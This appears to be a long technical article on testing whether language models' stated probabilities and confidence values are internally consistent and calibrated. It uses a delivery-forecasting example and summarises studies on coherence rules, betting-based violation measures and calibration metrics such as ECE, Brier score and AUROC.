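The first two columns are Potash's results, and the other two are derived from them. A gap of 0.8 would be ordinary for Claude Haiku and very unusual for GPT-6.1 Sol, so one tolerance can't suit both. A developer should measure the noise for the actual model, prompt and fields, since a confidence and a probability in the same record may vary together.

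A model's output can still vary at temperature 0, a setting that makes it favour its most likely tokens, so the variation still needs to be measured. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists small differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates among the remaining causes. It recommends selecting an exact model version and testing reworded prompts as well as repeated ones.

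A model's answers can vary very little between runs and still be inconsistent with one another. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, yet its probabilities contradicted one another. The tolerance for such a model should be little more than the allowance for rounding.

High noise causes the opposite problem by making the check too easy to pass. With Claude Haiku's tolerance, 0.03 and 0.10 count as the same value, although 0.10 is the point at which the $1,000 backup order becomes worth buying. The program should therefore also test whether the two values lead to the same decision. If they lead to different decisions, the record needs attention even when noise could explain the gap. Otherwise, the gap may not matter for this order.

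### Why a fixed cutoff misleads

A fixed limit on the difference in probability is too strict in the middle of the scale and too loose at the ends. With a limit of 0.10, a record with 0.45 and 0.56 fails, while one with 0.03 and 0.12 passes, although the larger value is four times the smaller. A fixed limit in log-odds can be too strict near the ends. The values 0.95 and 0.97 differ by 0.53 in log-odds, so a limit of 0.5 would reject the "no" record over what is probably rounding.

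Sorting each value into "high" or "low" is worse, because with a threshold of 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 count as a contradiction but 0.52 and 0.98 do not.

This affected a result in Ghosh and colleagues' study, which compared the models' stated confidence, adjusted to match past accuracy, with how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. Using a threshold of 0.5 fixed in advance, they found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement and only 9 of high stated confidence with low agreement, among 831 questions. Taken at face value, this means that the models understate their confidence far more often than they overstate it.

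Most of the imbalance came from the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the questions by model and type of task. In eight of the nine groups with enough data, the adjusted confidence never rose above 0.5, so those groups could not contain a case of high confidence. All 90 cases of hedging came from two groups, and all 9 cases of bluffing came from one. When the researchers subtracted one measure from the other instead of using a threshold, the differences centred on zero (mean −0.006, standard deviation 0.114).

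The near-zero mean doesn't establish that unadjusted confidence isn't biased in one direction. On these questions, both measures were close to accuracy on average, so their averages had to be fairly close to each other. The subtraction does show that a 10-to-1 imbalance can come almost entirely from the choice of cutoff.

### What to do with a record that fails

Converting units takes almost no work and is the right repair when the schema or a percent sign establishes the unit. It is a mistake to convert only because doing so makes the contradiction smaller, as reading 0.95 as 0.95% would for the "yes" record.

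Recomputing the answer and the confidence from the event probability, as with the repaired schema, takes little computation. This is reasonable if the developer has tested the probability field against outcomes, but otherwise it may spread an error in that field to the others. Rescaling a list of probabilities to sum to 1 has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Calibration*, even after rescaling, probabilities from separate yes/no questions differed from those the same system gave in a single multiple-choice question, by an average of 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen3.8-27B.

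Knowing which field to keep is harder. In Potash's study, when the two estimates differed by more than 0.5 log-odds, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was further from the truth on average than the calculated value (an error of 1.68 against 1.25). For Claude Haiku, the calculated value was worse (1.41, against 0.89 for the direct answer). A rule for choosing between fields therefore needs testing on each model.

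Asking the model again helps if the gap is noise. The new request should ask for one event probability in a fresh context, without the disputed numbers. Andrews and Sarkar found that even irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", can make probabilities less coherent. They also found that a guess of 70% from the person asking had one of the largest effects. For data extraction, *Correct and consistent extraction*, a page of course advice from the University of Maryland, suggests running the extraction several times and using an answer only if a high percentage of the runs agree.

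Repeating the question can't remove a contradiction that returns every time. Potash estimates this persistent part by averaging each question's gap over its *m* runs, squaring it, and subtracting the noise that remains in the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{m}$$

The square root is the persistent gap. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, which is not clearly different from zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, which is clearly above zero. So averaging several runs should reduce GLM's contradictions but would leave most of Gemini's.

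If the contradiction survives, the case for withholding the value is strong. When two estimates of the same quantity differ by 6.4 log-odds, at least one must be off by 3.2 or more. In Potash's study, the direct answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1, though the two most coherent models had very few large gaps. The software should make this decision itself. The Maryland page's author encourages asking models for "NA" when they are unsure, but reports little success with that.

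The buyer still has to decide when no probability is reported. If 0.03 is right, buying the backup wastes $700 on average, the $1,000 price less the $300 expected loss. If 0.95 is right, not buying it costs $8,500 more on average than buying it. Buying is the safer default until someone knows more. A reviewer might settle the question by phoning the supplier. If the call takes $50 of staff time, it is worth making when the chance of learning that the backup isn't needed is more than about 7%. The reviewer should see the original record and the failed check, not a cleaned-up version.

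Averaging the two fields is unsound. The mean of 0.95 and 0.03 is 0.49 for both versions of the record, even though the "no" version is consistent: 0.95 is the confidence that the event won't happen, and 0.03 is the probability that it will. Once the software converts that confidence into an event probability of 0.05, averaging it with 0.03 does little harm. In the "yes" version, 0.49 would be justified if each field were equally likely to be right, but nothing in the record supports that assumption. Averaging also hides the contradiction, because 0.49 looks like an ordinary uncertain forecast.

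### Consistent records with wrong content

A record can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, compares two prompt templates on six DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes. With the first template, 36.8% of the smallest model's faulty outputs had missing keys. With the second, none of the six models left out keys, and 99.7% to 100% of the faulty outputs had wrong values. Switching from the first template to the second reduced the number of faulty outputs for the smallest model but increased it for the other five.

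Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 customer requests and a small restaurant menu. The models had to turn each request into a JSON order, ask for clarification, or reject the order as unsafe. Li ran every request twice, once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The table gives the results with enforcement. An order counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, including sizes and allergies. An unsafe acceptance was an order the model accepted even though it conflicted with the menu or the customer's diet or allergies.

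| Model | Valid under the schema | Correct | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

When a customer asked for no dairy but also for cheese sauce on the fries, Qwen3 accepted the contradictory order and returned valid JSON. For an order of two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, it recorded two bowls, both with avocado.

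Enforcing the schema helped somewhat. It raised Llama's share of valid orders from 68.7% to 100% and cut its unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%, though the rise in correct orders, from 31.7% to 36.0%, could be chance. The exact-match rule is strict, since it counts leaving out a default size as an error. Because the test used an invented menu and a single prompt, the percentages are a poor guide to any real restaurant, but they are good evidence that output can be valid much more often than it is correct.

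Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules, and refusing to execute it if a check fails. For fields that affect safety, the software should ask the customer instead of repairing the order by itself. The buyer's software can similarly look up order 4471 in the delivery database and confirm the deadline and the latest tracking entry. If the model based its 0.03 on a truck carrying a different order, that lookup can reveal the mistake even though the record's numbers agree with one another.

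## Testing whether answers to related questions fit together

The numbers in a single record can agree because the model wrote the later ones to match the earlier ones. A model that has written 0.03 for a late delivery is likely to write 0.97 for one that isn't late, regardless of the tracking data, so the agreement mostly reflects subtraction. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, raise the same problem for lists of candidate answers, because a model that sees all the candidates in one prompt can use arithmetic to make their confidences sum to 1.

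It is therefore better to ask related questions in separate calls, so that the model can't see its other answers. Separate calls also resemble ordinary use. Andrews and Sarkar ask about each event in an independent session because that is how questions from different users reach a model.

Putting each question in a separate call matters less for models that return probabilities instead of text. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request instead of ten separate ones, its answers changed by 0.0116 on average, while repeating a request changed them by 0.0118. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models of this kind, and 19 passed every test of whether the other questions in a request affect an answer. A model that writes text needs separate calls because its earlier answers are in its context when it writes the next one.

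### Rules that related answers must obey

In the table, *L* is the event that order 4471 arrives late, *D* that it arrives damaged, and *T* that the goods are in a truck near the warehouse the day before the deadline. *P(L | T)* is the probability of *L* if *T* is true.

| Rule | Condition | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P(L)* + *P(not L)* = 1 | 0.03 for late, 0.80 for not late |
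| Conjunction | *P(L and D)* is at most the smaller of *P(L)* and *P(D)*, and at least *P(L)* + *P(D)* − 1 | 0.03 for late, 0.05 for late and damaged |
| Disjunction | *P(L or D)* = *P(L)* + *P(D)* − *P(L and D)* | 0.03 for late, 0.02 for damaged, 0.01 for both, 0.10 for either |
| Total probability | *P(L)* = *P(T)* *P(L \| T)* + *P(not T)* *P(L \| not T)* | 0.03 for late, when the parts give 0.20 |

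In the last row, which uses the supplier's delivery history, the probability that a truck is nearby is 0.67, and the probability of a late delivery is 0.03 if one is nearby and 0.55 if not. A model that gives these three probabilities but answers 0.03 when asked directly how likely a late delivery is has probably treated it as certain that a truck is nearby.

The wording of the questions affects the result. Feng counted a negation pair as coherent if its two probabilities summed to within 0.05 of 1. On average, 7% of pairs passed when a fixed template negated the question by asking whether it would be false to answer "yes", compared with 42% when the negation was a natural opposite. In 87% of the failures with the template, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, as one would expect if the models overlooked the negation.

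Li and colleagues also described the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its average deviation from the negation rule. Some apparent logical errors may therefore be sensitivity to wording, so a careful test includes several wordings of each question. The statements used to test the negation rule must also be exact opposites. "Arrives by 12 June" isn't the negation of "arrives after 12 June", because the order might never arrive.

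### Why one rule is not enough

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test of such rules on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, and asked separately about each event and about combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then put the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

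$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The deviations followed a pattern known from experiments on people. Expressions with as many plus terms as minus terms averaged close to zero. Those with an extra plus term came out too high, and those with two extra even higher. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

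One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths consider is that the models pull every judgment toward 0.5, as someone would who mixed a few imagined cases with a prior belief. If *θ* is the underlying probability, *N* the number of imagined cases and *β* the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, this is 0.8*θ* + 0.1. The extra 0.1 cancels in the first expression above, which has two plus and two minus terms, but leaves the second at 0.1. It has no effect on the negation rule either, since the two judgments still sum to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A developer who tested only negation would miss this bias completely. (The data fit an explanation based on random noise about as well, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge.)

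Newer models can do very well on the simplest rule. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied it almost perfectly.

### Measuring a contradiction as a betting profit

Violations of different rules are hard to compare in size, because probabilities that fail to sum to 1 and a conjunction rated more likely than one of its parts are different kinds of error. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure all violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

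The model's probabilities serve as opening prices. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *p* receives ln *p* − ln *a* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't. Either payment may be negative.

For the negation rule, let the model give *a* to the event and *b* to its opposite. The trader moves these prices to *p* and 1 − *p*, which sum to 1. The profit on both bets together is

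$$2\ln p - \ln a - \ln(1-b) \quad \text{if the event happens}$$

$$2\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-a) - \ln b \quad \text{if it does not}$$

Raising *p* increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln\frac{1-b}{b}\right]$$

The reconciled probability *p* is therefore halfway, in log-odds, between *a* and the value 1 − *b* that the other answer implies. Substituting this *p* into either profit gives the size of the violation:

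$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.03 that a delivery will be late and, in a separate call, 0.80 that it won't be. The two square roots are √(0.03 × 0.20) = 0.0775 and √(0.97 × 0.80) = 0.8809, which sum to 0.9584. The violation is −2 ln 0.9584, or about 0.085, and the reconciled probability that the delivery will be late is 0.0775/0.9584, or about 0.081.

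Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when *V* is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for a pair like 0.5 and 0.6. The supplier pair's violation is well above that threshold. Its probabilities add up to 0.17 less than 1, and a pair with the same shortfall in the middle of the scale (0.50 and 0.33) would have a violation of only 0.030.

The reconciled 0.081 is a compromise and isn't necessarily a better forecast. Andrews and Sarkar also base their measure on a guaranteed profit, but with fixed prices and a cap on the total bet. Their measure happens to give 0.085 here too, but the nearest coherent forecast on their scale is 0.115, the simple average of 0.03 and 0.20. The $1,000 backup order is worth buying at 0.115 but not at 0.081, so the purchase would depend on the choice of scale. Neither method uses information about which original answer is better.

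The profit does guarantee that the reconciled pair has a better total logarithmic score than the original pair, by 0.085, whatever happens to the delivery. But the buyer may care about only one of the two questions. If the order arrives on time, raising the forecast for "late" from 0.03 to 0.081 lowers the score on that question by 0.054, while raising the forecast for "on time" from 0.80 to 0.919 improves the score on the other by 0.139.

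### Whether coherent models forecast better

Paleka and colleagues tested whether models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, followed ten rules. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. They compared each model's average violation of the rules with its Brier score, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (lower is better).

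More coherent models generally forecast better, but the strength of the correlation depended on the rule. For the rule *P(A)* *P(B | A)* = *P(A and B)*, the correlation between violation and Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke the rule more tended to forecast slightly better. For all the rules together, it was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few models, and that the correlation arises partly because better models are better at both tasks.

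They also tested whether making a model's forecasts more coherent would make them more accurate. They used a program to put related questions to GPT-4o mini, reconcile the answers by the method above, and sometimes repeat the process on the results. The forecasts became more coherent under the rules used for reconciling, but neither their accuracy nor their coherence under other rules improved reliably. Coherence is therefore more useful for comparing models than for improving their forecasts.

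Andrews and Sarkar found an even stronger correlation between incoherence and Brier score across 15 models forecasting stock returns (rank correlation 0.91). But large differences in coherence came with only small differences in accuracy. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Contradictions also became more common when the questions were related in more complex ways. Adding questions that covered two stocks together, or that linked several days, raised the guaranteed profit. A developer whose questions overlap in complicated ways should test those overlaps, since a good result on simple pairs may not carry over.

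### Tests that require the model to infer a hidden fact

The total-probability rule is harder to satisfy when the model isn't told which facts matter. Potash tested this in October 2026 on seven recent models, using the same 1,590 prompts for each. Each item contains records from which the model must infer an unstated fact, such as whether a news source is careful or which of three faults a pump has. In separate calls, the model estimates the probability of the target event, of each possible unstated fact, and of the event given each one. An item with two possible facts takes five calls.

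In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. The correct probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so overall it is

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the value calculated from its answers for the parts. If a model got all the parts right but answered 0.40 directly, the residual would be 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 means the two probabilities differ by about 2.5 percentage points.

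Potash asked some items in three wordings and could therefore distinguish the persistent residual, which remains across wordings, from noise caused by rewording. Residuals of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for one item suggest noise, while 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 suggest a contradiction that rewording won't remove. In the table, an asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% interval excludes zero. The last column gives the rank correlation between residual size and the direct answer's error.

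| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.40 |

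The two most coherent models were within about two percentage points of their own calculated values on average. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the persistent figure is a root mean square, which gives large misses more weight. DeepSeek's median residual was 0.013, so it was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. The persistent figures come from 83 cases and have wide intervals. Opus's 0.00, for example, could be as high as 0.14.

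A fixed correction would not remove most of the persistent part, because a model's direct answer was too high on some items and too low on others. The mean residual depended heavily on the kind of item. It was at most 0.055 for every model on the synthetic items that stated every probability. It was largest on items that gave only verbal evidence, such as "usually", and whose target was true only if several linked claims were all true, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

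More reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

In one case, DeepSeek answered every part of a question correctly but got the final answer wrong. The question was how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on it. Combining DeepSeek's answers to the parts gives the correct probability, 0.605, but it answered 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The two rates differ because technicians used slow charging more on one production line than on the other.

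### Why larger residuals go with larger errors

In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is mechanical. Let *e* be the error of the direct answer in log-odds and *e′* the error of the calculated value. The residual is their difference, so

$$|r| = |e - e'| \le |e| + |e'|$$

A large residual means that at least one of the two estimates has a large error. The residual includes the direct answer's error, so the two correlate even when the residual carries no other information. If the two estimates' errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. Errors shared by both estimates would lower that baseline, because they cancel in the residual. Difficult items on which both estimates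 scatter widely would raise it.

The warning is useful even if it is partly mechanical, because the buyer wants to find bad forecasts and can calculate a residual without knowing the outcome. But replacing direct answers with calculated ones does not solve the problem, because the calculated value was closer to the truth for only 39% to 49% of all items, depending on the model.

### Using contradictions to correct confidence

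When a question has several incompatible answers, contradictions between a model's confidence values for those answers can help correct them. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this effect suggestibility, because including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information about the subject.

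Their method has the model generate alternative answers, called distractors, and rate each one in its own prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If *f*(*c*) is the confidence in answer *c*, and *c*₀ is the original answer, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\right)}$$

The weight *u* is small when a distractor repeats other distractors, and *k* is small when the distractor doesn't contradict the original answer. Both weights come from a separate language model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

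Suppose a model extracts "12 June" as the due date in a contract, with a confidence of 0.90. In separate prompts, it gives 0.60 to "21 June", 0.60 to "the 21st of June" and 0.30 to "12 July". The two versions of 21 June each get a *u* of 0.5, and all the other weights are 1. The total is 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.80, so the corrected confidence is 0.90/1.80 = 0.50. Without the weights, 21 June would count twice, raising the total to 2.40 and lowering the confidence to 0.375.

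The method can lower a confidence but not raise it. If the total is below 1, the maximum in the formula keeps the original value unchanged, because the distractors the model generated may not include the right answer. For the pair 0.03 and 0.80, the total is 0.83, so neither value changes.

The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated answers that match the original. If the corrected confidence were 0.50 and four of five repeated extractions gave 12 June, the result would be (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65. The table gives the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, for trivia questions (TriviaQA), harder factual questions (SimpleQA) and claims in generated biographies.

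| Model and task | Original confidence | Normalized | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.433 | 0.191 | 0.076 |

Normalizing reduced the error in every row, and averaging with repeated answers usually reduced it further. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, DINCO with 10 calls did better than counting matches among 100 repeated answers. Without the weights, however, normalizing raised the error from 0.240 to 0.358.

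These figures are less encouraging for structured records because the confidence in the table is the token probability of "Yes" when the model judges whether an answer is correct, not a written number like those in a confidence field. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that needs only written numbers. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, its calibration error was 0.161, still better than the 0.220 from counting matches among repeated answers, but its AUROC was only 0.605, against 0.750 for counting matches. A company that wants to know which answers to send to a reviewer would do better to repeat the question and count matching answers.

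The method also depends on the prompt inflating all competing answers by about the same factor. If a model has learned a wrong date and assigns it 0.95, with almost 0 for every alternative, the total is close to 1, so the correction leaves the error in place.

### Coherent answers can all be wrong

A model that mistakes another truck for the one carrying order 4471 may repeat the mistake in every call and still pass every test, because its wrong answers fit together. In Potash's study, direct answers with a residual of at most 0.1 were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, depending on the model.

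A model can also give coherent answers by ignoring the question. Feng included a reference model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the rate for guessing. It gives one half to every yes/no question and to its negation, so each pair sums to 1, and rewording a question doesn't change the probabilities. It fails only when a rule requires unequal probabilities. For example, if two of four options are merged, the merged option should get one half, but the reference model gives one third to each of the three remaining options.

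This makes a coherence score a poor target on its own. Flattening a model's probabilities toward equal values leaves its most likely answer unchanged and moves its coherence score toward 89.4. A developer who chose settings by coherence alone could end up with a model that gives nearly the same probability to an order in a truck outside the warehouse and one still at the factory.

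## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that assigns a probability of one half to every yes/no question is coherent but useless, so evaluating its confidence also requires checking which answers were right. This takes more than one metric, because confidence values can be too high or too low overall, and they can also be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Five ways to score the same 200 answers

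Suppose a model extracts 200 due dates from contracts and staff check them all. The model gives 100 of the dates a confidence of 0.95, and 85 of these are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.60, and 55 of these are correct.

A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against stated confidence. In this example, accuracy is 0.85 at a stated confidence of 0.95, and 0.55 at 0.60. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, but both of these lie below it, so the model is overconfident. When a model uses many confidence values, the tester sorts them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and plots each bin's average confidence and accuracy. A good diagram also shows the number of answers in each bin, since a bin of five answers can land far from the diagonal by chance.

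*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b| = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.85-0.95| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.55-0.60| = 0.075$$

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If 50 answers at 0.91 are all right and 45 of 50 answers at 0.99 are right, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to ECE. The choice of bins also affects the result, especially when a model often outputs round numbers that fall on a bin's edge. Chance adds to ECE as well. A perfectly calibrated model that used 0.95 and 0.60 equally often would average an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size.

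The *Brier score* and the *log score* avoid bins by scoring each answer separately. With *c* as the confidence and *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right]$$

Lower scores are better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

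AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In the example, if each right date is paired with each wrong one, the right date has the higher confidence in 45.5% of pairs and the same confidence in 44.6%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.68.

The table applies these metrics to the same 200 dates with different confidence values.

| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
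|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.194 | 0.593 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.555 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 for every date | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 and 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.865 | 0.68 |

Writing 0.70 for every date gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which dates to check. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it is the same for the calibrated values in the second row and the overconfident ones in the last. Raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score but increases the log score by almost half. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would make the log score infinite, so testers have to cap the values, and the result then depends on the cap.

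The Brier score also depends on how hard the task is. When the answers fall into groups that share a confidence value, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the mean squared distance from the diagonal, which is 0.006 here. Resolution, which is 0.0225 here, measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy of 0.70. Uncertainty is the score for giving a confidence of 0.70 every time, which is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

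A developer who compares confidence signals by ECE alone can choose the worse one. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and therefore the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and their adjusted stated confidence mostly stayed close to that rate.

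For a company that stores some answers without review, the most useful figure is the error rate among answers above its confidence threshold. Suppose reviewing a date costs $6 and a wrong date costs $60. Review then saves money when the chance of an error is above 10%. If 15% of the dates marked 0.95 are wrong, staff should review them, even though a confidence of 0.95 implies an error rate of only 5%.

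The same metrics work for an event probability, with *y* as 1 if the event happened. The AUROC then measures how well the probabilities separate events that happened from events that didn't, rather than right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 0.9 to every order that turns out late and 0.1 to every other order, its event probabilities have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC of its confidence in its answers is undefined, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

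### Probabilities near zero

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 orders with no late delivery, the upper bound on the rate of late deliveries is still about 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a confidence of 0.999, which means an error rate of one in a thousand.

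Supporting a claim of 0.1% in this way takes about 3,000 orders without a late delivery. Even a model whose 0.1% is exactly right would pass only 5% of the time, because 3,000 orders would include three late deliveries on average. Estimating the rate takes even more data. With 20 late deliveries in 20,000 orders, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.15%.

ECE and the Brier score are not very sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a model writes 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01. Its ECE is 0.009, and its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had written 0.01, though its log score is 25% worse. The mistake can still be expensive. If a late delivery would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $500 at 0.001 and $5,000 at 0.01, so only the second figure justifies a $1,000 backup order.

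Low probabilities therefore need their own bins, such as 0.001 to 0.003 and 0.003 to 0.01, instead of one bin from 0 to 0.1. When the bins contain little data, a tester can add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. For example, if a model gives 1,000 orders an average probability of 0.004 of arriving late, the expected number of late deliveries is four. Twelve would be strong evidence that the model's probabilities are too low, because the chance of twelve or more is about 1 in 1,000 if the probabilities are correct and the orders are independent.

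### Four signals and what they cost

If a developer doubts the written confidence, the main alternatives to measure are the token probability of the answer, the model's judgment of its own answer, known as P(True), and the agreement among repeated answers.

| Signal | Extra model calls | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None, if written with the answer | No |
| Token probability | None | Yes |
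| P(True) | One | Only if read from the token "True" |
| Agreement among samples | One per sample | No |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that sampling *k* answers takes *k* times as much compute as the single-call methods. Of the four signals, only a written value can serve directly as an event probability. As with the biased coin, a model may always give the more likely answer, so the other outcome can still be possible even when all the samples agree.

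Early studies differed on which confidence signal was best. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence.

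*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Confidence scores that a second model assigned from hedging words such as "probably" had better calibration and AUROC than written numbers or token probabilities. Part of that advantage was an artefact in the small models, which often ignored the instructions. The second model scored those responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong.

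### Easy questions and hard ones

The best recent result for stated confidence comes from trivia questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 return an answer and a confidence in one JSON record. In a second call, each model wrote the probability that its answer was true. In three more calls, it answered the question again from scratch. The table covers 99 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark.

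| Signal | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC | Sonnet ECE | Sonnet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

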